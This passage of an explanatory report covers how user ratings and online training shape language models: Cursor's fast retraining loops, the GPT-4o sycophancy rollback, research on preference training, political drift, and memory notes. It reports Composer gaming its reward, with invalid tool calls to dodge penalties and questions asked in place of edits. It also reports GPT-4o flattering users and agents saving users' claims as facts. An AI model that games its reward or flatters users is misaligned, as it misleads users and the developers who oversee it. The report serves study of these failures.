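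Thanks are harder to interpret than complaints. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) used simulated users and retrained small models every night on the day's attempts that a judge had accepted. On shopping tasks, one judge that read the users' reactions counted attempts as successful when users had politely given up, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, and four of its five runs stayed close to the results of training on the true outcomes for two weeks.

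The same careful version failed on customer-service tasks, where the simulated customers could not see whether the agent had carried out their request. It classified their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it passed on for training were failures that the customer had thanked the agent for. The woman with the bakery plan is in the same position, because her thumbs-up can't reflect information she doesn't have. Across 97 two-week runs on the shopping tasks, models trained on a larger share of failures tended to perform worse at the end (rank correlation −0.81).

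### Retraining every few hours

Programming tools have a better signal, since a programmer can run the code. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has built some of the fastest documented training loops on it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe its 2025 system for Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. Pressing the Tab key accepts it. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, a suggestion is worth on average

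0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so training favours showing a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also takes account of a suggestion's size and of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The training method requires reactions to the version it is about to update, so Cursor releases a version, collects reactions, adjusts the weights and releases the next one. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours, which yields plenty of data because Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. They therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and rejected far fewer.

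Developers have to decide what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open imitation of Cursor's loop that records a rejection whenever the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. If a programmer stops to answer the phone, the model is therefore trained as if its suggestion were bad.

Aiming for a high acceptance rate can also favour a large number of short, simple suggestions. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that the company realised this after first aiming for the highest possible rate with its assistant Copilot. GitHub now also counts the characters that programmers accept and keep. An early version trained by reinforcement learning wrote overlong completions padded with comments, until GitHub penalised unnecessary comments. For a related feature that suggests the next edit, GitHub trained the model against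 a grader it designed. The model could then learn from code that no user had reacted to, but the result depended on how well the grader judged edits.

In March 2026, Cursor reported a similar loop for Composer, an agent that carries out larger programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes releasing a new version as often as every five hours, after automatically testing each one for serious regressions. In a comparison run on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

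Composer also learned to exploit two faults in its reward. It uses tools, for example to read files, and Cursor at first discarded every training example with an invalid tool call. Composer therefore learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a penalty. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as failures. The second fault was that part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so asking a clarifying question carried no risk of a penalty. With Tab's simplified reward, an edit with a 20% chance of success is worth −0.05 on average and a question is worth 0. Composer began to ask more and edit less, and the share of replies with edits would have dropped steeply if Cursor had not noticed and changed the reward.

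Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is less likely to succeed in live training, because real users trying to finish their work are less likely than a benchmark to reward it. This is plausible for code that doesn't run. But users can often mistake a clarifying question for care, and Cursor caught its model asking questions instead of editing by monitoring how often it made edits, which no individual user could see. Each training round takes five hours, so a faulty reward can affect almost five versions of the model in a day.

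### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

When a product's users have no quick way to test an answer, an update can make the model flatter them, as happened with GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

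OpenAI has published two explanations of the sycophancy. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, is more specific. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and it added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

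The company called this an early assessment, and neither account reports a test that removed one change at a time. The company also said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Later research gives more reason to suspect memory. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question and measured how often models agreed when they should have objected. The profile raised that rate by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The researchers invented the users and designed each question to elicit agreement with one of them, so memories from ordinary use may have a smaller effect.

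Before the launch, most of OpenAI's evidence was favourable. The new model did well on automatic tests, and in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users, the small group who had it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mainly worried about tone and style. Nobody had flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. The company gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and launched the model.

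OpenAI then changed its launch rules. It can now block a release over behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, based on testers' judgement alone, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to evaluate models for sycophancy, run a trial phase with volunteers in some cases, and announce known limitations with each update. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* points out that OpenAI's published specification already included the instruction "don't be sycophantic", but the launch process did not include a check that models followed it.

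The episode shows that user ratings influenced the model's behaviour, but not that the effect grew over several rounds of training. The update was in use for only a few days, and OpenAI doesn't report training on the ratings it received then. User feedback also helped to end the episode, because the company was monitoring it that weekend along with other signals. If the problem had been less obvious, the update might have stayed in place long enough for its ratings to be used in training the next version.

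### How much weight ratings can carry

A short calculation shows how adding one signal can weaken another. Suppose the chatbot could give the woman with the bakery plan either an agreeable answer or a candid one. The agreeable answer scores 0.8 on predicted user rating and 0.4 on the primary reward, which stands for accuracy and usefulness. The candid answer scores 0.6 and 0.7. If user rating has a share w of the total weight, the agreeable answer wins when

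0.8w + 0.4(1 − w) > 0.6w + 0.7(1 − w)

which is true when w is above 60%. Now suppose the primary reward and an existing rating signal start with a weight of 1 each, and two teams each propose a new signal based on user approval, with a weight of 0.4.

| Reward signals | Share of user rating | Agreeable answer | Candid answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 0.600 | 0.650 |
| With one new signal | 58% | 0.633 | 0.642 |
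| With both new signals | 64% | 0.657 | 0.636 |

Each signal passes a test on its own because the candid answer still scores higher. When both are used, the agreeable answer scores higher, even though the primary reward hasn't changed. The numbers are invented, but OpenAI describes the same pattern, in which changes looked good individually but went wrong in combination.

Crossing the threshold changes the model gradually. Under the exponential formula for preference training with λ = 5, one update using the scores in the last row of the table raises the agreeable share from 50% to only 53%. If each later version starts from the previous one and the scores stay the same, ten such updates raise it to 74%. A provider that compares each update only with the previous version could approve all ten because each change is small.

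The threshold also depends on how far apart the scores are. It equals the difference in primary reward divided by the sum of the two differences, here 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2), or 60%. If the two answers' predicted ratings differed by 0.4 instead of 0.2, the threshold would fall to 43%. A statement that ratings have "only" half of the weight therefore means little unless the provider also reports how far apart the scores are.

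Han and colleagues trained a model to predict which messages would earn a heart, then used its predictions as a reward with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, alongside weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. They tested the three resulting chatbots on live users, and each answered at least a million prompts. The rate of hearts rose by 9.7% with a weight of 0.1 and by 28% with a weight of 0.3. On automatic tests, helpfulness fell further as the weight increased, while safety fell by a similar amount with either weight. The chatbot's tone became more bubbly, and when the researchers optimized too strongly for hearts, it ended its messages with "Bye! Sending Love!"

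The predictor also gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses their request. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. The experiment shows that a live signal with a modest weight can change a chatbot's manner. Sycophancy was not among the main outcomes, so the experiment does not show whether the chatbot also became more willing to endorse weak plans.

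### Does preference training cause sycophancy?

Researchers disagree about how much of the problem starts with people's preferences. The theory by Shapira and colleagues doesn't hold that preference training always increases sycophancy. It gives a condition. Let p be the share of agreeing answers before training, and take the average of e^(λ × reward) separately over the agreeing answers (m₁) and the correcting ones (m₀). The share after training is

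p × m₁ / (p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀)

which is larger than p only when m₁ is larger than m₀. A few very high scores can decide this. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers score 0, one in ten is so charming that it scores 2, and every correcting answer scores 0.5. Correcting answers are better on average (0.5 against 0.2). From an even start, a gentle push of λ = 0.5 lowers the agreeing share to 48%, but a push of λ = 2 raises it to 70%.

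Even if raters usually prefer agreement, preference training won't necessarily make a model more sycophantic. Suppose an agreeing answer wins 60% of the time in nine out of ten kinds of comparison, and 1% of the time in the tenth, where agreeing would be dangerous. It wins 54% of comparisons overall. But the standard scoring method uses the logarithm of the odds, which gives extra weight to lopsided results, so agreeing answers get a slightly lower average score. Gentle preference training would then reduce sycophancy.

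To see how often reward models favour agreement, Shapira and his co-authors took a set of questions in which the user suggests something false, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on 30–40% of the questions. As the researchers sampled more answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement rose on those questions and fell on the other 60–70%, as the theory predicted.

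In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) instead tested three open models whose developers had released a version after each training stage. The table gives the sycophancy scores, in percent, after supervised fine-tuning and then after preference training.

| Test | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct answer when the user objects | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
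| Agreeing with the user's stated opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Protecting the user's self-image when giving advice | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. In every case, the model had reached at least 92% of its later score by the end of supervised fine-tuning. The largest late increase came after preference training, when OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% in a final stage that trains on results a program can check.

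Yang and colleagues also estimated how sycophantic the training data was by measuring how much each example activated a pattern inside the model that they had linked to sycophancy. Fine-tuning examples and preference examples scored about the same on average, but the models had seen 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. In the preference data of all three models, preferred answers scored higher than rejected ones. The theory starts from this same bias, so the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, since the bias exists but had a small and inconsistent effect in these models.

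Some of the remaining disagreement comes from what each study counts. Yao and colleagues note that a model changes its answer only when the user's influence outweighs the model's initial confidence. Their finished models were more confident than the pretrained ones, so they switched less often when a question contained a false suggestion, even though the suggestion influenced them just as much. Counting only changed answers could therefore make a model seem less influenced by users than it is.

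### What open models can't show about live ratings

Yang and colleagues' models learned from fixed sets of preferences assembled by their developers. OpenAI also trained on clicks from people using its product. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show how much the source of a preference can matter. They graded about 42,000 examples from three public data sets on how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In the table, the gap is the percentage of examples in which the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the other answer did, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

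| Data set | Who chose | Gap overall | Gap when the user's moral claim was invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as users | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to an open website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Overall, the preference for agreement was weak. Ties were the most common result in each data set, and the preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had stated a fact correctly. But the visitors to Chatbot Arena, the closest of the three groups to ordinary users of a product, strongly favoured agreement with invalid claims about morals and relationships. Their overall preference for agreement rose from 7.8 points on low-stakes questions to 16.3 on high-stakes ones, while the crowdworkers' fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

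This fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues, who expect sycophancy to be worse when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the answers. Someone with a mistaken belief is likely to put it in the question and then reward the answer that agrees with it, whereas an independent rater may not share the belief. The comparison between data sets doesn't test the conjecture properly, because the data sets also differ in their questions and instructions. A proper test would have both the question writers and other people rate the same answers.

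Open models therefore can't settle how live ratings affect a model. Yang and colleagues' result shows that preference training need not add much sycophancy, and that a model may still be sycophantic if its provider removes ratings altogether. It doesn't show how the same models would have changed if their developers had trained them over repeated rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from their own users.

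The large share already present after fine-tuning may partly reflect other models' preference training. Much of the fine-tuning data came from leading commercial models that had already been trained on people's preferences. If people's approval made those models more agreeable, their example answers could pass this on to SmolLM3 or Tülu 3, and a stage-by-stage comparison would attribute it to fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but could not trace the influence, because the commercial models' training data isn't public.

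Whether this is a feedback loop depends on who trains on the text. When a small open model learns from a company's larger model, the influence runs one way unless the small model's answers reach the larger one. When a company fine-tunes its next model on answers from its current one, this creates a feedback loop, and users' past approval can still shape the new model even if the company has stopped using ratings. To measure this effect, a developer could fine-tune two copies of a pretrained model on answers to the same prompts, one on answers written by people and the other on answers from a preference-trained model, and compare their sycophancy before any preference training.

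### Choices and their costs

The simplest precaution is to cap the weight of ratings. In the bakery example, any cap below 60% keeps the candid answer ahead. But the threshold differs between pairs of answers. If the candid answer led by only 0.05 on the primary reward, the agreeable one would win as soon as ratings had more than 20% of the weight. A cap therefore protects users only where the primary reward scores the better answer clearly higher. It also gives up some of what users like. Han and colleagues considered a weight of 0.1 a good balance because helpfulness barely fell, but it brought only about a third of the increase in hearts that the larger weight did.

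Delayed measures let users see how an answer turned out before they judge it. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". The company could ask the woman six months later whether the advice on her bakery had been useful. She would know much more by then, but she may have had hundreds of other conversations, the company would have released several new model versions, and people whose businesses failed might be less likely to reply. Han and colleagues caution that long-term signals such as continued use are much harder to predict from a single response.

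Return visits are the easiest delayed measure to collect, but they are a poor substitute for satisfaction. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success for ChatGPT before the update. People in experiments say they are more willing to return to a sycophantic model, so rewarding return visits could strengthen the same loop with a longer delay. Asking users later about the outcome, or checking whether code is still in use after a month, is more likely to measure benefit.

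A more precise remedy makes the reward depend on whether the user was right. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from agreeing answers only when the user's claim is false. The penalty is (1/λ) × ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative. If all answers of each kind score alike, the penalty is the amount by which the agreeable answer outscores the candid one. With 80% of the weight on ratings, the agreeable answer to the bakery plan scores 0.72 and the candid one 0.62, so the penalty is 0.10. If the plan had been sound, the agreeable answer would have kept its full score. Shapira and colleagues prove that this correction changes the trained model less than any other that stops training from increasing agreement with false claims.

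This approach prevents sycophancy from increasing but doesn't remove what is already there, and by Yang and colleagues' measurements, most of it is there before preference training begins. It also requires a program that can tell when a user is wrong and when an answer agrees with them. The grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built for this purpose matched the majority of human labels on 92% of 299 examples. Training against such a grader would push the model towards answers the grader misjudges, such as those that endorse a claim by leaving out the objections to it. For many personal plans, nobody knows at the time whether the user is right.

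A provider can also discard a signal. OpenAI would lose information by doing this, since it finds that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The provider would also need a replacement for the signal, and an AI judge can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. One set of rules rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 values, they trained a small model on rules that stressed the value and on rules that stressed its opposite. Stressing the value produced more inappropriate agreement in all 20 cases, by 3 points on average. The researchers had picked these values because they expected them to cause this problem, and values drawn at random increased inappropriate agreement in some cases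 and reduced it in others.

A provider keeps more of the benefit of user ratings if it discards only some of them. It could train on ratings where users can check the answer, as with a refund period or a piece of code, and use the rest only to alert its staff. Kongsilp's experiments suggest that the resulting gains might not last. The runs that learned only from clear verdicts had clean training examples but few of them. They slowly lost their gains, and by day 60 they did no better than models that had judged their own work.

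Providers also need to choose carefully which examples to discard, because a model can learn to avoid penalties by producing outputs that will be discarded. Composer's broken tool calls became common because Cursor discarded those examples. Similarly, if a provider discarded every conversation in which its chatbot declined to judge a plan, while users kept giving honest criticism a thumbs-down, training would favour a chatbot that declines whenever its criticism would be unwelcome.

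## When different audiences train different models

The same reward signal can push two models in different directions if different people supply the ratings. Suppose two companies release nearly identical chatbots, and one happens to attract slightly more Democrats and the other slightly more Republicans. Each company trains its next version on its own users' clicks. The chatbots' political answers move apart, more people notice which one suits them, and the audiences separate further.

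In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) call this reinforcing loop the centrifugal alignment spiral. It works only if people choose between models partly on political grounds, if each audience's feedback changes its model in ways that last and extend beyond the rated answers, and if those changes influence which model people choose.

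### Who chooses which model

In a companion experiment, 1,884 participants in the United States judged answers from four AI systems and later picked one to use, with a reward for accuracy. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 in the later one with the reward, so paying for accuracy did not eliminate it.

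Participants also tended to return to a system they had preferred before. They did so in 71% of cases, compared with 25% if they had picked at random. The published estimates imply a rate of about 77% for participants who saw brand names and 65% for those who saw neutral labels. Brand loyalty therefore explains only part of this tendency, and some people may have returned to a system because it gave better answers.

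Similar sorting appears in ordinary use. *@Grok Is This True?* covers about 1.67 million fact-checking requests that X users sent to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. Users who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity.

This sorting is still mild. In a market with two models and equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, a 20-point gap would give each model an audience split 60 to 40.

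### What partisan feedback does to a model

To measure the effect of feedback, Törnberg and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on simulated ratings, one from an audience that was 90% Democratic and the other from an audience that was 90% Republican. The questions came from OpinionQA, a data set of Pew Research Center surveys with separate results for Democrats and Republicans. The model wrote eight answers to each of 500 questions. Simulated Democrats preferred the answer most popular with real Democrats and rejected the least popular, and simulated Republicans did the same based on the answers of real Republicans.

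The researchers then gave both copies 160 new questions on which the parties strongly disagree. On average over five runs, the two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, chose different answers to 40.9% of the questions, compared with 20.6% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1% for Mistral-7B. In every run, the copy with the mostly Democratic audience gave answers that Democrats liked more.

Some of the disagreement is chance, but how much is unknown because the study did not train pairs of copies on the same audience for comparison. The disagreement also depended heavily on the strength of training. With gentler training, the copies disagreed on only 3.1% of the questions for Qwen and 3.8% for Mistral, even with the same 90/10 audiences.

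The copies also differed on subjects missing from their training. The researchers left one of four political areas, such as economic policy and welfare, out of training and then tested the copies on it. Qwen's copies disagreed on 39.8% of these questions, or 33.7% when the instructions were worded differently, and kept at least about two thirds of their partisan gap. Mistral's copies differed in a consistent political direction mainly on economic policy and welfare. GPT-OSS's copies also disagreed, but not always along party lines. Depending on the model, a provider that discards ratings on immigration could therefore still shift the model's answers about immigration by training it on ratings about taxes.

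### Mixing the audiences

The simplest way to break the loop is to pool feedback, so that every model learns from all users, not just its own. Törnberg and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-0.5B, an even smaller model, by replacing part of each copy's partisan audience with people drawn from the whole survey population. The second column of the table shows the resulting audiences if that population is evenly divided.

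| Share of pooled feedback | Approximate split of each audience | Questions with different answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90/10 | 31.9% |
| 25% | 80/20 | 21.3% |
| 50% | 70/30 | 16.9% |
| 75% | 60/40 | 10.0% |
| All | 50/50 | 3.8% |

Pooling half of the feedback removed about half of the avoidable disagreement, so even partial pooling helps. The 60/40 row matches the sorting in the choice experiment, which suggests that audiences like today's would produce much smaller differences than the headline figures. The 3.8% that remains under full pooling is a rough estimate of how much two copies differ by chance.

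Each row comes from a single run, so the exact size of the change from one row to the next means little. In a second run with the same settings as the first row, the copies differed on 26.9% of questions. That run was part of a test of how feedback accumulates, in which disagreement rose from 20.6% with 10 simulated raters per question to 32.9% with 50. The additional raters provided more feedback of the same kind, and their opinions were no more extreme.

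### A simulated market

No experiment has run the whole loop, so Törnberg and colleagues simulated it with 5,000 users and four models. Each user and each model has a position between −1 (left) and 1 (right). In every round, users choose a model, with a preference for one close to their own views, and then each model moves:

next position = position + η × (audience average − position) − λ × position

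Here η is how strongly the model responds to its audience. The last term is regularisation, which pulls the model back towards a shared baseline with strength λ (unrelated to the λ in earlier formulas). With a fixed audience that averages 0.32, as a 90/10 audience does here, a model with η = 0.05 settles at 0.27 if λ is 0.01 and at 0.16 if λ is 0.05.

In the main simulation, small initial differences between the models grew over 100 rounds. The models mostly kept their original order, so the one that happened to start furthest to the right usually ended there. Shuffling the ratings among the models without changing who used which model removed most of the separation, and pooling the feedback had a similar effect.

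Whether the differences grow depends on α, which measures how much political fit influences users' choices. Users in the simulation are 0.41 from the centre on average. While all four models are still near the centre, each round therefore multiplies the distance between any two of them by about

1 + η × (0.41α − 1) − λ

With the main settings of η = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, the distance grows only if α is above 2.9. The main simulation uses α = 4, which makes the distance grow by about 2% per round at first. Increasing λ to 0.05 raises the threshold to 4.9, so with α still at 4 the distance shrinks by about 2% per round.

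The choice experiment can't determine α, because people may have reacted strongly to slight differences between the systems or weakly to large ones. Under different assumptions, Törnberg and colleagues obtain values of 1.03, 2.02, 2.07 and 4.03. Only 4.03 exceeds 2.9, so the main simulation describes the upper end of a plausible range. Users' habit of returning to the same model, which the main simulation leaves out, strengthens the loop and could change the outcome in a borderline case.

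Regularisation has a drawback that the simulation doesn't include. It limits every change that training on users' ratings would produce, so a provider that relies on it alone would also slow down improvements unrelated to politics.

### The missing link

The ratings in these experiments were synthetic, and the researchers chose the 90/10 split to make an effect visible. Nobody has yet shown that users choose models based on the differences such training produces. Participants in the companion experiment chose among existing systems that already had reputations. Some Republicans, for example, may prefer Grok because of Elon Musk rather than its answers. Törnberg and colleagues propose a blind test in which people choose between the two trained copies.

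People can recognise a strong political lean. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026), most participants correctly perceived the lean of a bot designed to be left- or right-wing. A difference that arises from ratings could be much harder to notice.

Models on the market already differ politically, at least when forced to take sides. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports a test in which the research group Convovo asked two models to name a candidate in 479 American elections. When GPT-6.1 Sol picked a major-party candidate, it chose the Democrat about 97% of the time, while Grok 4.7 chose the Republican about 92% of the time. But these answers came through the developer interface with web search on, and the ordinary chat apps refused the same question. With search off and the candidates' names supplied, Grok refused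 all three times it was asked in 441 of the 479 elections. The contrast is weaker on policy questions. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model tested, yet still gave one-sided left-leaning answers more often than one-sided right-leaning ones.

Feedback may not have caused such differences, since a company can also change a model's politics directly through training data or instructions. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots and found clear political change only in Grok. If users' ratings were already making chatbots diverge politically, one might expect more of them to have changed.

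### One model for everybody

A provider could instead keep a single model and let it adapt to each person. Törnberg and colleagues tested this by training one copy of each model on an even mixture of Democratic and Republican preferences, with each user's party labelled. Mistral then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to 19–24% of new questions, compared with 3–4% for Qwen. GPT-OSS's results varied with the wording of the prompt. Mistral had shown the smallest difference between separately trained copies and Qwen the largest, so adapting to individuals may partly replace shifting the model's answers for everyone. The evidence for this is weak because there was only one run per model.

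Timoneda (2026) found in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* that companies' systems handle this in very different ways. In 7,500 conversations with six systems, scripted users revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk and then asked about a topic. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT moved towards every user's view, while Google's Gemma refused to take a position with anyone. Claude answered 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else, though it did not adopt their views. Grok accommodated conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers. All six adapted to the user on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and five kept the same position with every user on climate change and Nazism. Developers can therefore influence, topic by topic, how far a system adapts to a user's politics.

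This can happen even when users don't state their politics. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that a stated ideology had a larger effect than any other biographical detail in every model it tested. But *AI Pandering* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok also adjusted to views they could only infer from several turns of conversation.

Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) ran the most realistic test of stored memory, using people's own accounts. In the last days before the midterms, 160 ChatGPT users in five states asked questions about the election, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated the answers without being told whether memory was on. Memory moved answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. ChatGPT openly recommended a candidate in only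 2 of 576 answers about how to vote, both with memory on. These results are preliminary, and a shift this small would be hard for any one user to detect. The study measured the shift at one moment, so it doesn't show whether the slant grows as memory accumulates.

### When notes outlive the conversation

A stored note can carry a user's claim into later answers, like the one that called the bakery plan well prepared, and those answers may encourage the user to repeat the claim. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested most of this sequence with 16 models in two agent programs that decide what to write down. In one task, a scripted user insisted that people should never throw things away and should catalogue every item under a method called "Sentimental Archiving". When the researchers then erased the conversation, kept the agent's notes and asked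 for a decluttering guide for a client, the agent told the client to catalogue everything.

Across all tasks, later answers relied on the user's claim in 68.1% of runs if the agent had saved it and 35.6% if it hadn't. The latest models relied on the claim less often overall, but saving it made a greater relative difference for them (40.8% against 16.8%). In 38.8% of runs the agent recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it, for example by recording an opinion as an established fact about the user. Agents chose what to save, so the runs with and without notes might have differed in other ways, but a gap of 28.4 percentage points remained when Mao and colleagues compared runs of the same task.

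Much of the problem may come from how software shortens conversations. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) gave models invented conversations in which a user defended a mistaken view, then asked a related question. They counted how often a model that would otherwise have been right adopted the user's error. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 did so 5.7% of the time when it had the whole conversation in context. The rate rose to between 18.1% and 41.2% when notes from three commercial memory systems replaced the conversation. These notes tended to keep what the user had said and drop the assistant's correction. On science questions, the rate never exceeded 4%.

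This helps explain why long histories and short profiles have different effects. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested short user profiles, they also varied what else the model read.

| Added before the question | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The user's profile | +7.0 |
| The profile, then a long conversation with that user | +3.5 |
| The profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.4 |
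| A long personal conversation, no profile | +1.7 to +2.6 |
| A long technical conversation, no profile | −1.5 |

A profile of somebody else made little difference, so length alone doesn't explain the increase in agreement. A profile has the most influence when it comes directly before the question. The personal conversations raised agreement even when they came from a different invented user, so some of the effect comes from personal talk in general.

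Results from real chat histories are similar but less uniform. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of chats from 38 American students. Memory profiles made from the chats increased overly agreeable advice by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% in Claude Sonnet 4, but had no significant effect in GPT 5.1. Political explanations moved closer to users' views only when the model could infer those views accurately. Even artificial chats unrelated to the user made two models more agreeable, unlike the technical conversations above, so the effect of long text varies between models.

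Turning memory off would also remove its benefits. When the user in Bensal and colleagues' conversations was right, the stored notes led the models to correct 72–87% of their wrong answers to moral questions. Mao and colleagues, who tested only MiniMax-M3, found that more selective repairs helped. In one of the two agent programs, reliance on the user's claim in the same subject area was 36.3% without any repair. It fell to 33.6% when the user took the claim back in conversation, to 30.3% when the user asked the agent to correct the note, and to 27.8% when the agent was told to treat all notes as unverified. Strongly instructing the agent not to save such claims worked about as well as correcting the notes afterwards.

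### What a provider can choose

The options differ in where they leave political disagreement.

| Use of feedback | Likely result | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, each model learns from its own audience | Models may move apart | Early differences in audience can become permanent |
| Pooled, all models learn from everyone | Models stay close together | Someone must decide whose ratings count, and how much |
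| Personalised, one model adapts to each user | One model serves people who disagree | Differences are hidden in private chats, and mistaken notes persist |

In an article from Stanford GSB, the political scientist Andrew Hall says that offering models with different views could lower the stakes, because no company would seem to dictate values to everyone. But he doubts whether it is good for people to choose an AI that tells them only what they already believe. If the models were openly labelled, users would at least know what they had chosen, which they don't with hidden drift or silent personalisation.

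Knowing about personalisation doesn't fully protect users. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* analyses an adviser whose objective includes both accuracy and how well off its user feels. Users who understand this can discount the predictable slant, but they still learn less because the advice responds less to the facts. Users who don't understand it mistake the slant for information about the facts.

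A provider can combine the options, for instance by pooling ratings on political questions and personalising only tone and format. It would also need to keep notes about a user's politics out of the model's context, because a model trained on pooled ratings can still adapt to what it reads about a user.

### Who sets the shared target

When a provider pools ratings from different groups, choosing how much weight to give each group is a political decision, because it can change the model's answer. Suppose 70% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans prefer an answer that favours rent control over one that opposes it. If three quarters of the ratings come from Democrats, the favourable answer wins with 57.5%. If the provider gives both parties equal weight, the same answer loses with 45%, even though nobody's opinion has changed.

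Counting every click equally gives the most influence to whoever clicks most. Weighting feedback by population represents people who rarely give it, but may let a majority outvote a minority on matters that mainly affect the minority. A provider can also train the model to explain both positions, but must then decide which disputes call for this. For factual questions, such as those about climate change or the date of an election, popularity among users is the wrong target, and the provider needs reference data that doesn't depend on their ratings. Regularisation also requires the provider to choose a "neutral" baseline, which in the simulation is just zero on a scale.

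Pooling within one company also doesn't reduce the differences between companies, where Törnberg and colleagues' spiral mainly operates. They suggest shared reference data sets, common tests and independent audits, but expect companies to resist in order to protect their data and please their existing users. They therefore see a role for governments in making such cooperation possible, and for the public in setting and challenging the shared target. That leaves open who counts as the public. Giving Democrats and Republicans equal weight leaves out Americans who support neither party and offers no guidance for users in other countries.

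## Managing machine-written text in training data

A provider can choose which of its own users' ratings to train on, but it has much less control over the text it collects from the web. Chatbots write or edit a growing share of that text. A model's phrases and mistakes can therefore reach later models, including those of other companies, even if no user has rated the output.

### How much there is

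Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of crawlable web pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. They used 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls since January 2019 in Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers train on. A simple random sample would have included few pages from the best-connected sites, so they sampled those sites more heavily and then weighted the results to match the whole archive. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

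| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| On the most central sites | 11.6% |
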